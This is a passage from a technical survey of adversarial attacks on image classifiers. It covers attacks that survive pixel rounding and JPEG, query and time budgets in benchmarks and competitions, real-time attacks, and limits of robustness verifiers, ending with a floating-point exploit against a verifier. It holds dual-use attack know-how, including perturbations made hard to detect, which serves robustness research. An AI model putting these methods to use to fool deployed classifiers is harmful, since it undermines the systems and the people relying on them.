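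| Decoupling Direction and Norm | 2 step sizes, with 50 steps each |

The Carlini-Wagner attack and L2 PGD performed about equally under this limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly better when the distortion was low, and L2 PGD was better on the adversarially trained network when the typical change reached about four levels. The Carlini-Wagner attack had twenty Adam steps for each value of c, far fewer than the 10,000 in Carlini and Wagner's own tests. The limit appears to count only the attacks' own iterations, not the quantiser's additional passes.

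### JPEG and later rounding methods

Whole pixel values are enough for formats such as PNG, but JPEG files store rounded frequency coefficients instead. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, which measure how strongly different patterns of light and dark appear in it. It then divides each coefficient by a number from a fixed table and rounds the result to an integer.

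Suppose the number in the JPEG quantization table is 16 and the original coefficient is 32, which the file stores as 2. If an attack raises the coefficient to 37, dividing by 16 gives 2.31, which rounds back to 2, and the change is lost. Rounding up to 3 preserves the direction of the change, but the coefficient becomes 48, a change of 16 instead of 5. Rounding can therefore cause much larger errors in JPEG than in PNG.

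In *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2022) extended their quantiser to JPEG and added a control on the largest change to the image. This control could be especially useful for JPEG, because changing one coefficient alters pixels throughout the block, and several such changes can add up at the same pixel. They report that the method adds no extra distortion and needs little computation. The resulting files also challenged defences that rely on JPEG compression to remove perturbations.

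A perturbation that people can't see may still leave statistical traces. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, borrow methods from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images, to make perturbations hard for statistical tests to detect. They also detect adversarial images using the tools for finding hidden messages.

*DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on transfer attacks, in which the attacker usually saves an image computed on one model and uses it against another. Its first method rounds each fractional value up or down, using the gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss. This method is very close to the 2020 quantiser with an unlimited λ, although the paper presents the use of gradients for rounding as new.

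The second method in *DMS* changes fewer pixels. It estimates the effect of adding or subtracting one level at each pixel using integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path between two images. It then keeps the most useful changes, for example the top 20%, and drops the fractional parts of the pixel values. The share of pixels is set in advance, whereas the quantiser searches for a different λ for each image. Across two datasets, ten models and 14 attacks, Zhu and colleagues report that their methods preserved attacks better than rounding to the nearest integer, always rounding down or always rounding up.

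Rounding disrupts attacks even more when each input can take only two values. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) studies malware detectors whose features are either 0 or 1, and proposes a rounding method that changes as few features as possible. This method preserved the success of σ-zero, an L0 attack, much better than deterministic or random rounding did. With the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, the gap between rounded and unrounded results was more noticeable for all three rounding methods. L2 attacks tend to spread small changes over many features, while L0 attacks concentrate theirs on a few, so rounding alters more of an L2 attack.

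### Rounding at every iteration

An attack that rounds pixel values during the search can use later steps to correct for the effects of rounding. One version of the Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) attack, which Rony and colleagues published in 2019, does this. DDN is a minimum-norm attack named for choosing the perturbation's direction separately from its length.

At each iteration, DDN takes a step of length α along the gradient of the loss, and then rescales the whole perturbation to a length ρ:

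x′ = xₜ + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

xₜ₊₁ = clip( x + ρ · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂ )

Here x is the original image and xₜ is the current one. DDN increases ρ by a small percentage if the current image doesn't fool the model, and reduces it by the same percentage if it does. The perturbation therefore grows and shrinks around the decision boundary, and the attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. In the quantised version, the clipping step also rounds every value to the nearest integer. This needs no extra passes through the network and ensures that every image the attack tests can be stored.

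However, plain rounding makes the length of the change harder to control. In the 100-gradient comparison, Bonnet and colleagues increased or reduced the length, ρ, by 5% at a time. Their smaller starting length on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 100 levels. Spread over 268,203 values, this is a typical change of only 0.19 levels per value, and if the changes follow a bell curve, rounding resets about 99% of them to zero. Reaching a typical change of 0.3 levels would take about nine increases of 5% in a 50-step run, and rounding would still reset most values.

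DDN performed worse than L2 PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack in that comparison, and on the ordinary ResNet-50 it was worse even than the iterated sign method. But the other attacks used the quantiser while DDN used plain rounding, so the result doesn't show that DDN's search is weaker. An earlier comparison by Rony and colleagues had the opposite bias because, as Bonnet and colleagues point out, it compared DDN with attacks that could return fractional values.

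To find out how much the rounding mattered, Bonnet and colleagues put their quantiser inside DDN. At each iteration, the quantiser chooses the λ that brings the rounded perturbation's length closest to ρ, rather than the smallest λ that fools the model. The length depends only on the pixel values, so this search needs a gradient for the ratios but no forward passes.

Bonnet and colleagues compared three versions of DDN, again with 100 gradients each. Plain rounding at every iteration worked worst. Running DDN without rounding and applying the quantiser once at the end was better, and applying the quantiser at every iteration was best. With this change, they consider DDN, L2 PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack about equally efficient.

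Attackers can also round during the search to prepare for a defence. *Dithering Defense* tests a defence that reduces an image to a few colour levels and spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours. In the tests with an informed attacker, three attacks (PGD, a version with momentum, and one that transforms parts of the image) can reduce their input to 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 levels before calculating a gradient, either every time or with a probability of one half. The paper runs each attack with all ten combinations and reports the worst result for the defence. This rounding imitates what the defended model will receive, so it doesn't by itself ensure that the attacker's own image can be stored.

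### Searching without gradients

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradients that the quantiser and the greedy search need. For this case, Bu and colleagues designed DFA, an attack that tests only images with whole-number pixel values. The attacker needs the probability of every label, but doesn't need to know how the system converts pixel values before they reach the network. Bu and colleagues found that several other attacks described as black-box, including ZOO, AutoZOOM and GenAttack, use the conversion directly, so they rely on information that a real black-box attacker may lack.

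DFA changes each pixel value by a whole number between −ε and ε, and clips the resulting image to the range from 0 to 255. It then scores each candidate image, with lower scores being better. An image that succeeds scores zero. Otherwise, the score for a targeted attack is 1 minus the probability of the target label. For an untargeted attack, it is 1 minus the second-highest probability, since the correct label normally has the highest.

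The attack begins with five random perturbations and calls the two with the lowest scores good and the other three bad. It then repeats these steps:

1. Copy one of the good perturbations and pick a few of its values at random (ten for ImageNet).
2. At each of these values, check whether more of the bad perturbations are higher or lower than the good one.
3. Narrow the allowed range on that side, and draw a new whole number from what remains.
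4. Make three new perturbations in this way, query the model with each, and keep the best five of the eight.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 levels and the good perturbation changes a pixel value by +4, while the three bad ones change it by +9, +7 and −2. Two of the bad changes are higher than +4, so DFA picks an upper limit between 4 and 7. If it picks 6, it draws the new change from the whole numbers between −10 and 6. The limit applies only to that new perturbation, and the next starts again from the full range.

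In one demonstration with a budget of 20 levels, DFA made Inception v3 label an image of a flamingo as "hook" after 388 iterations, or about 1,170 queries at three per iteration plus the initial five.

To save queries on ImageNet, DFA searches for a perturbation of 100 by 100 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image. Enlarging can create fractional pixel values, so the code presumably has to round them afterwards. Rounding can't undo a successful attack as long as it happens before the query.

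Bu and colleagues compared DFA with other black-box attacks on 100 ImageNet images. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10 levels (an L∞ limit), except for ZOO and AutoZOOM, which had a looser L2 limit. Success rates are for images with whole pixel values, and the last column is for untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries | Typical change (levels) |
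|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 99% | 4,746 | 96% | 12,740 | 4.1 |
| GenAttack | 93% | 4,008 | 84% | 12,369 | 6.4 |
| NES-PGD | 77% | 4,741 | 47% | 13,421 | 7.4 |
| AutoZOOM | 57% | 2,224 | 43% | 14,322 | 7.7 |
| Bandits | 12% | 4,595 | – | – | 9.5 |
| ZOO | 5% | 85,368 | 5% | 203,683 | 1.1 |

DFA had the highest success rate in both settings and used about as many queries as most of the others, though GenAttack needed slightly fewer. The query comparison somewhat favours the older attacks, because their counts are for real-valued adversarial examples, many of which failed after rounding. AutoZOOM's low untargeted count also depends on its looser limit. When Bu and colleagues reduced that limit from 20 to 12, AutoZOOM's mean rose to 4,971 queries, even though 12 was still above the mean L2 length of DFA's perturbations, 8.33.

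DFA is not designed to reduce the magnitude of its perturbations. Random whole numbers between −10 and 10, enlarged in the same way, would produce a typical change of about 4 levels, almost exactly what DFA produced. Its distortion is lower than that of most other attacks in the table, probably because enlarging a small perturbation averages neighbouring values.

An attacker with access to gradients has little reason to use DFA. On the same images, the iterated sign method with whole-level steps succeeded slightly more often, and it normally needs tens of gradients instead of thousands of queries. DFA is more useful when gradients are unavailable or misleading. Bu and colleagues used it against the defence that won the 2017 competition, an ensemble of four networks that each remove noise from the image first. DFA fooled the ensemble on all 100 images within the competition's limit of 32 levels.

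DFA was also tested on 200 digits from a public challenge to attack an adversarially trained MNIST model. It succeeded on 21 of them (10.5%). The best white-box attack reported for the challenge at the time succeeded on the same 21 and took a similar amount of time.

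## Limits on seconds, iterations and queries

A longer search may find adversarial examples that a shorter one misses, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows when the attack had to stop. Evaluators often set this limit to compare attacks on equal terms or to save money, and they can extend it if the results look doubtful. In other cases, the limit comes from the situation, such as when an attacker has to alter a spoken command before the speaker finishes.

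### What each unit counts

A limit in seconds caps how long an attack can run, but an attack's running time depends on the hardware, model and software. In their *AttackBench* benchmark, Cinà and colleagues ran the L0 attack σ-zero on five CIFAR-10 models, with about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through each. The attack took 4.3 seconds on the fastest model and 292 seconds on the slowest.

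Running time can also depend heavily on the software library. The basic iterative method and PGD are nearly the same attack, and both used about 2,000 passes in AttackBench. With batches of 128 images, the basic iterative method took 692 seconds in Foolbox and PGD took 282 seconds in AdvLib. With one image at a time, they took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. AdvLib is the only library that lets each image in a batch have its own ε, so the Foolbox code probably had to process many images separately.

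The number of iterations doesn't depend on the hardware, but the work per iteration can vary greatly between attacks. Suppose two papers each report an attack with 100 iterations. Attack A makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration. Attack B calculates the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per iteration, and it restarts from five random points.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
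|---|---|---|
| Iterations per run | 100 | 100 |
| Passes per iteration | 2 | 3 |
| Runs | 1 | 5 |
| Total queries | 200 | 1,500 |

If B fools more images than A, that may be because it searches better or just because it had 7.5 times as many queries. B would complete only 66 iterations of its first run if it were limited to A's 200 queries.

In AttackBench, the ART library's version of DeepFool made about five backward passes for every forward pass, while Foolbox's version made one. At two passes per step, the long runs in Carlini and Wagner's tests come to 400,000 queries per image.

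Counting queries gives a fairer comparison than counting iterations, but it treats every pass as equal, whether the pass runs forward or backward and whether the model is small or large. It also excludes any work on the attacker's own models. In black-box attacks, a query that returns the probability of every label gives the attacker more information than one that returns only the chosen label.

### Five seconds per image

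The best-known test with a time limit is the competition that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted programs that attacked images or classified them. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then every defence on the results. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

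Each program had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. If it took longer, the organisers interrupted it and gave it the next batch. An attack scored nothing for images it hadn't finished. *CAAD 2018* (2018) gives the same time limit, which includes start-up time, and specifies a machine with an NVIDIA Tesla K80 graphics processor and 24 GB of memory.

For each batch, the organisers picked an L∞ budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixel levels at random and passed it to the attack. They then projected the attack's images onto that budget, so exceeding it gave no advantage. One team prepared for all 13 whole-number budgets from 4 to 16, the range that *CAAD 2018* gives. The organisers had therefore probably announced the full range and then used four values from it.

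Two GitHub repositories, *targeted adversarial training* and *adversarial assault*, contain copies of the instructions, which specify PNG files of 299 by 299 pixels for both input and output. PNG files normally store pixel values as whole numbers, so the attacks had to work after rounding, even though the organisers' description of a digital attack lets the attacker choose exact floating-point values.

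An attack's score was essentially the share of its attempts, across every pairing of image and defence, that caused an error. The table shows the five best untargeted attacks and the organisers' best baseline.

| Team | Score | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 0.782 | 423 |
| Sangxia | 0.777 | 421 |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 497 |
| iwiwi | 0.769 | 76 |
| toshi_k | 0.756 | 448 |
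| Fast gradient sign method (baseline) | 0.346 | 17 |

Four of the five used more than 80% of the time allowed. The top five targeted attacks also came close to the limit, taking 392 to 495 seconds. The limit affected how teams designed their attacks. One entry, *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack*, used 14 iterations so that it would finish in time, and its repository notes that more iterations or more models would easily make it stronger.

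The number of iterations is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. TSAIL's winning untargeted attack ran only ten iterations, but each one used eight networks, so every image needed 80 backward passes through a network. None of these passes counted as queries to the defences, because the attackers had no access to the defences and relied on transfer from their own networks.

Other teams saved time by dropping networks during the search. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, found that undefended networks usually gave a wrong label within three or four iterations, while adversarially trained ones took longer. He therefore chose which networks to include at each iteration, so that later iterations could focus on the harder ones. The team FatFingers, which came third among the targeted attacks, either assigned each network a number of iterations in advance or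 dropped it once its loss was small enough.

The time limit also affects how to read the defences' scores. The winning defence labelled 95.3% of the altered images correctly, averaged over all the attacks, but the attackers had about five seconds per image and could not query the defence. Even with these limits, one attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 11.8%.

### How AttackBench stops an attack

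AttackBench instead limits queries, allowing each attack 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of one forward and one backward pass. This limit is common, and Cinà and colleagues consider it sufficient for attacks to converge.

Cinà and colleagues wanted to enforce the limit without editing the attacks' code, since edits could introduce errors. They put the model inside a wrapper that passes data to and from the attack and counts the forward and backward passes for each image. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label, as if the attack had failed, and sets the gradient to zero. The attack can keep running, but it gets no more useful information about that image. Other images in the same batch continue until they reach their own limits.

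The wrapper also stores the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation found during the attack. Many attacks return whichever image they reach last. An attack might fool the model with an L2 distance of 0.4 at step 600, then end at step 1,000 on an image the model classifies correctly. The attack's own code would return that failed image, while AttackBench would record 0.4. The benchmark's results may therefore be better than those a user would get from the same software.

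AttackBench compares all attacks by the smallest perturbation they find, so for a fixed-budget attack it has to search for the smallest ε that works. It starts with a given ε, which is one pixel level for L∞, and doubles it after a failure or halves it after a success. Once it has one ε that works and one that doesn't, it repeatedly tests a value between them. The search's ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each run gets about 200 passes, or about 100 steps.

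This procedure penalises restarts heavily. An attack that uses five restarts of 100 steps at each ε needs 1,000 passes per ε, so it uses up the budget after two values instead of ten. Cinà and colleagues found this problem in ART's version of APGD, which restarts five times by default, while the original code starts once. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, ART's version scored 26% on AttackBench's main measure, compared with 90.9% for the original.

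### The optimality score

The measure, called optimality, compares each attack with the best results from all the attacks in the benchmark. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest perturbation that any attack found and treat these perturbations as the output of one ideal attack. They then plot robust accuracy against ε for the real attack and for the ideal one. The curve starts at the model's normal accuracy and falls as ε grows, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. The score is

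optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack fools the model on every image, and A and A* are the areas under the real and ideal curves from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the ideal on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and an attack fools it at L∞ distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09. The best distances that any attack found are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, so ε₀ is 0.06. Because the model starts with 100% accuracy, the area under each curve is the average distance, with anything above 0.06 counted as 0.06. This gives A = 0.0325 and A* = 0.03, and the attack's optimality is

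(0.06 − 0.0325) / (0.06 − 0.03) = 92%

The attack would also score 92% if it never fooled the model on the fourth image, because any distance above ε₀ counts the same. AttackBench therefore reports the overall success rate separately. The final ranking uses each attack's average optimality across several models, so an attack can't reach the top by working well on only one.

If every attack that contributes to the ideal attack misses a closer adversarial example, an attack can score 100% without finding the smallest perturbation. The ideal attack also uses much more computation. For L∞ on CIFAR-10, it combines 33 implementations, with up to 66,000 passes per image, so a single attack with 2,000 passes is unlikely to match it everywhere, and none did.

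### Rankings and runtimes

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some with defences and some without. They report 815 experiments in total, but their breakdown by norm and dataset adds up to 650. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores of individual attacks.

The table gives the two best attacks in each category, with their optimality and runtime on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. Targeted APGD tries several wrong labels and keeps the best result. PDPGD, like FMN, is a minimum-norm attack.

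| Dataset and norm | Best attack | Second-best attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | σ-zero: 98.4%, 292 s | FMN: 85.3%, 279 s |
| CIFAR-10, L1 | PDPGD: 93.2%, 280 s | L1-APGD: 90.9%, 892 s |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | DDN: 92.9%, 278 s | APGD: 92.9%, 709 s |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | targeted APGD: 97.6%, 626 s | APGD: 97.5%, 712 s |
| ImageNet, L0 | σ-zero: 99.8%, 345 s | FMN: 87.5%, 359 s |
| ImageNet, L1 | L1-APGD: 98.0%, 1,086 s | PDPGD: 97.3%, 339 s |
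| ImageNet, L2 | DDN: 98.6%, 336 s | targeted APGD: 98.1%, 325 s |
| ImageNet, L∞ | targeted APGD: 99.2%, 359 s | PDPGD: 98.2%, 409 s |

The strongest attack is not always worth the extra time it takes. On ImageNet with the L1 norm, L1-APGD beat PDPGD by less than a point but took three times as long. VFGA, an L0 attack that stops as soon as it succeeds, was much faster than σ-zero. It fooled CIFAR-10 models on 94.4% of images with an average of 406 passes, but its success rate fell to 63.6% on ImageNet.

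The runtimes for L0 attacks on CIFAR-10 match the times that Cinà and colleagues list for the slowest of the five models, but the published numbers of passes are averages over all five. Dividing the runtime by the number of passes would therefore give the wrong time per pass.

Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient so that its size doesn't determine how far the image moves. None of the winners uses a fixed step size. Large early steps cover most of the distance and smaller later steps refine the result, which seems especially useful when the number of steps is limited.

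Attacks can rank differently under a different limit. DDN leads in L2 in AttackBench, but it trailed in Bonnet and colleagues' comparison, which allowed 100 gradients and required whole-number pixel values. AttackBench keeps pixel values in range but doesn't require whole numbers, so its rankings may not hold for images saved to a file. It also had to shorten the Carlini-Wagner attack to fit the budget. The L∞ version ranked among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with 62.5% optimality, but it might do better with the number of steps it was designed for.

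### Different code for the same attack

The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% in L2 and 97% in L∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different loss functions by default. A researcher who ran only the original code with these settings would have found many fewer close adversarial examples, and might have wrongly concluded that the algorithm was weak or the model was robust.

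Some attacks failed to finish at all. Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors but describe only three:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from misclassified images, crashes if any image in the batch still has its correct label after the starting phase.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks fails when an image's label equals the number of classes, because the code looks for an entry beyond the end of a list.
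- Foolbox's L0 version of FMN also looks for an entry that doesn't exist, during its projection step.

An unsuitable default, such as ART's five restarts under a tight budget, is harder to notice than a crash because the result looks plausible, even though it is far too favourable to the model.

### When the budget is too small

An attack that runs out of queries can make a model look more robust than it is, as can one that mishandles the pixel range. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly before the attack, and the attack fools it on 30 of them within 200 queries, 55 within 2,000 and 65 within 20,000. The robust accuracy is then 70%, 45% or 35%, depending on the query limit. If the evaluator keeps every success, a longer run can lower this figure but not raise it. The L1 ensemble of Scionis and colleagues had this advantage because of its larger query budget.

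A short limit can also distort comparisons between models. Huang's result from the 2017 competition suggests that four iterations would be enough to fool most undefended networks but too few for many adversarially trained ones. FatFingers likewise found that adversarially trained models took significantly more iterations to fool at a high rate. With such a short limit, some of the apparent benefit of adversarial training would come from stopping the attack too soon, though the training may still help.

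Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that developers who test a model with a weak attack may deploy it with a false sense of security. A simple check is to double the attack's time, iteration or query limit and see whether robust accuracy falls. If it does, the original limit was too low. If it doesn't, the attack may have found nearly every adversarial example it can, or it may be stuck, for example because the gradients carry no useful information. If it is stuck, more time wouldn't help and the evaluator would need a different attack.

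A small budget is appropriate when it matches a real attacker's limits. If a company blocks an account after 500 requests, the success rate at 500 queries is the right measure of attacks from one account. It doesn't show how often attackers with more accounts or a copy of the model would succeed.

### Query limits for black-box attacks

The competition described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) allowed each attack 1,000 queries per image. The software connecting the attack to the model returned an error for any further query. If an attack produced no adversarial example, the organisers recorded a plain grey image as a worst-case result.

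AIcrowd's *challenge rules* also limited attacks to 900 seconds for ten images on a K80 graphics processor, or 90 seconds each, and required models to process an image within 40 milliseconds. A thousand queries, sent one after another, would therefore take at most 40 seconds and leave at least 50 seconds for the attack's own calculations. The limit on model speed prevented slow models from using up the attacker's time, and the query limit meant that attackers with fast code could not send extra queries.

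Some black-box attacks need well over a thousand queries. DFA, the whole-number attack described earlier, needed almost 5,000 on average, even when any wrong label counted as success.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of such attacks. It implements 29 attacks that query the target model and 30 transfer attacks that don't, and includes 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Each evaluation runs one attack on a set of images against one model with one group of settings.

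Researchers have found that images far from the model's decision boundary take more queries, whichever query-based attack is used, because it is harder to find a direction that leads to a wrong label. A query limit therefore mostly removes successes on those images, so two studies with the same limit may get different success rates simply because they chose different images.

The effect of a query limit also depends on the model. The relatively recent ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to attack with queries than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to smoother decision boundaries. Under a tight limit, the newer networks would look more robust, but this wouldn't show that they have fewer adversarial examples within ε.

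Zheng and colleagues also found that the most query-efficient attacks use a surrogate, which is the attacker's own substitute for the target model. These attacks still need the target's probabilities, but the attacker uses the surrogate to choose which changes to try. Passes through the surrogate don't count as queries, so an attacker can do more computation on it and send fewer requests to the target. This helps an attacker who pays per request or wants to avoid attention, but it means that the query count understates the total computation.

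It is less clear that queries improve transfer attacks, which start from an image computed on several surrogates. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) tested this in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that, contrary to earlier claims, refining the attack with queries brought little or no benefit. The two results are compatible because a surrogate can make a query-based attack more efficient even if a few queries add little to an attack that already uses several surrogates.

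### Inputs that are still arriving

The attacks so far start with a complete image. With live speech or video, the attacker has to begin before the whole input exists and can't change the part that has already passed. In an ordinary attack, every entry of the perturbation can depend on the whole input. In a real-time attack, the change at time t can depend only on what arrived before t:

δₜ = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

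where g is the attacker's rule for choosing the next change.

Suppose a device records a one-second spoken command as 16,000 samples. If the attacker listens to half of it and then takes 0.05 seconds to calculate a perturbation, another 800 samples pass and only 7,200 remain to alter. Starting earlier leaves more samples to alter but gives the attacker less information about the command. An iterative search is usually too slow for this. When Cinà and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images one at a time, the five best L∞ attacks took about 9 to 12 seconds.

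Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) designed an attack for this situation in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, with speech commands as their example. They do the slow search in advance, using an ordinary attack with access to each full recording to find good perturbations for many examples. They then train a second network to imitate those perturbations from only the part of the recording that would be available by that point in a real attack. During the real attack, this network predicts perturbations quickly, without searching.

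An attacker who alters speech in real time has to choose each perturbation without hearing the rest of the command. An attacker with the full recording could use any of the same perturbations, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often. A low success rate in real time therefore doesn't show that the speech model is robust to altered recordings.

### Choosing which inputs to alter

An attacker may also see a series of complete inputs but be able to alter only a few of them. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Online Adversarial Attacks*. Inputs arrive one by one, the attacker may alter at most k of them, and each decision to alter an input or let it pass is final.

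They relate this to the secretary problem, a puzzle about when to stop looking. An employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one immediately, and wants to hire the best. A good strategy is to reject the first few candidates and then hire the next one who is better than all of them.

With three inputs and one chance to attack, the attacker would let the first pass and then alter the next one that looks easier than the first. This picks the easiest input in three of the six possible orders, so it succeeds half the time, compared with a third for a random choice. For a long series, the best strategy lets about the first 37% of the inputs pass and picks the easiest one with a probability of about 37%.

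Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues propose an algorithm called Virtual+ for attackers with several chances. It too uses the first part of the series to set a threshold, then attacks later inputs that exceed it. They also consider an attacker who can't see inside the target model and must use a surrogate to estimate how much damage each attack would do. In their experiments, the simple fast gradient sign method sometimes did better than stronger attacks. When an attacker has only a few chances, success depends on choosing vulnerable inputs as well as on searching each one thoroughly.

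### Perturbations computed in advance

The fastest attack computes its perturbation before the input appears. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can make a network mislabel most natural images. The attacker computes it once from a set of sample images, then adds it to each new image without querying the network or computing a gradient.

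An attacker who adds a stored perturbation to an image still has to clip each result to the pixel range, but doesn't have to round it if the perturbation consists of whole numbers. The calculation then takes one addition and one clip per value, which is fast enough for live video. The perturbation fits each image less well, however, because it isn't based on that image's particular features.

The iwiwi team's entry in the 2017 competition is a compromise between a fixed perturbation and a full search. The team trained a network against eight classifiers to turn an image into a perturbation. The network produces 13 perturbations at once, one for each budget from 4 to 16 levels. It also takes the gradient from one of the classifiers as input, so the attack still has to compute that gradient for each image.

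This attack took a median of 76 seconds per 100 images, less than a fifth of the winner's time, and came fourth with a score of 0.769 against the winner's 0.782. The competition timed only the finished program, not the training, for which the team says it used more computing power than earlier work of this kind.

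## What the constraints mean for proofs of robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It takes a network, an image x and a budget ε, and tries to establish that

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in [0, 1]ᵈ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where m is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The verifier may find a proof, return a counterexample (an input in this region that changes the label), or give no answer, often because it ran out of time.

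The simplest verifiers use intervals. Suppose two pixels, a and b, can each be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and a neuron computes 2a − b. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The verifier computes such intervals for every layer, and if the interval for m stays above zero, this proves robustness. But the intervals can be too wide. If two neurons both output a and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Verifiers that use more computation avoid this by splitting the region into smaller pieces or by turning the network into a system of equations for a solver.

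*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier reports that it is. It is complete if it reports robustness for every image where the network is robust. If an attack's failure to find an adversarial example counted as a proof of robustness, the attack would be complete but not sound, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist.

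### From real-valued regions to storable images

Verifiers normally treat pixels as real numbers. A proof that covers every real-valued image within ε of the original therefore covers every storable image in that range. But a counterexample may have fractional pixel values, which an 8-bit file can't store, so finding one doesn't prove that a storable counterexample exists.

| Result for the real-valued region | What follows for storable images |
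|---|---|
| Proof | None within ε changes the label |
| Counterexample with whole pixel values | At least one changes the label |
| Counterexample with fractional pixel values | Still unknown |
| No answer | Still unknown |

In the earlier two-pixel example, the label flipped when the two pixel changes added up to at least 4.6 levels. With an L∞ budget of 2.4 levels, a verifier that allows real-valued pixels can correctly return (2.3, 2.3) as a counterexample. But a storable image can change each pixel by at most two levels, for a total of 4, so no storable image within this budget fools the model. A real-valued counterexample therefore doesn't establish that a storable one exists.

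Reducing the budget to two levels would fix this case, but not every case. For example, a network might mislabel an image only when a pixel changes by 1.3 to 1.7 levels. A verifier that is complete for real numbers would never prove this network robust at a budget of two levels, although the network labels every storable image correctly. Bu and colleagues therefore class five verification methods, including MIPVerify and Planet, as complete for real-valued images but incomplete for integer ones.

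### Counterexamples after rounding

Six of the 20 tools that Bu and colleagues tested before and after rounding were verifiers. The table gives results for five of them, all on MNIST.

| Tool | Sample | Counterexamples before rounding | Still working after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 100 images | 42% | 0% |
| Planet | 20 images | 100% | 46% |
| DeepGo | 1,000 images made from one original | 25.4% | 25.2% |
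| DLV | 20 images | 90% | 90% |
| SafeCV | 100 images | 100% | 100% |

DLV and SafeCV lost nothing because DLV works with discrete values and SafeCV only changes pixels to the minimum or maximum value. MIPVerify also uses whole-number variables, but they record which neurons are active, and its pixel values can still be fractions. Its counterexamples probably lay very close to the decision boundary, as those of minimum-norm attacks do.

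Bu and colleagues tested one rounded version of each counterexample, and another storable image nearby may well have fooled the model, so the fall from 42% to 0 doesn't mean that the model was robust on those 42 images. For Planet, 46% of 20 images is 9.2 images, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong or refer to a different sample.

One could also require the solver to use whole pixel values. This would match the constraint on real images, but it would add a whole-number variable for every pixel (784 for an MNIST digit) to a problem that is already hard to solve.

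### A budget of 76.5 levels

MNIST studies often use an L∞ budget of 0.3, which is 76.5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. A pixel with an original value of 100 can take any real value from 23.5 to 176.5, but a file can only store the integers from 24 to 176. The usable budget is therefore 76 levels, or about 0.298, and a proof at 76/255 covers the same set of images that can be stored as a proof at 0.3 does.

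The smaller budget makes verification easier without excluding any storable image. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, so reducing each limit by half a level typically removes more than 99% of the region's volume across 784 pixels.

Bu and colleagues ran DeepPoly, a verifier based on bounds, and reported a rate of 45% at a budget of 0.3 and 44% at 76/255. DeepPoly doesn't search for counterexamples, so the rate is presumably the share of images it could not prove robust. If so, the extra half level in the 0.3 budget prevented a proof for about one image in a hundred.

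Rounding the budget down is nearly useless for L2. The squared length of a whole-number perturbation is a whole number, so a budget of 0.5, or 127.5 levels, only drops to about 127.499.

### When the arithmetic breaks the proof

The argument that a proof covers storable images holds only if the proof is correct for the network that actually runs. Most proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, whereas in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both.

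Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to contradict MIPVerify. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the region where the correct label's lead is smallest.
3. Make tiny random changes around that point until the running network gives a wrong label.

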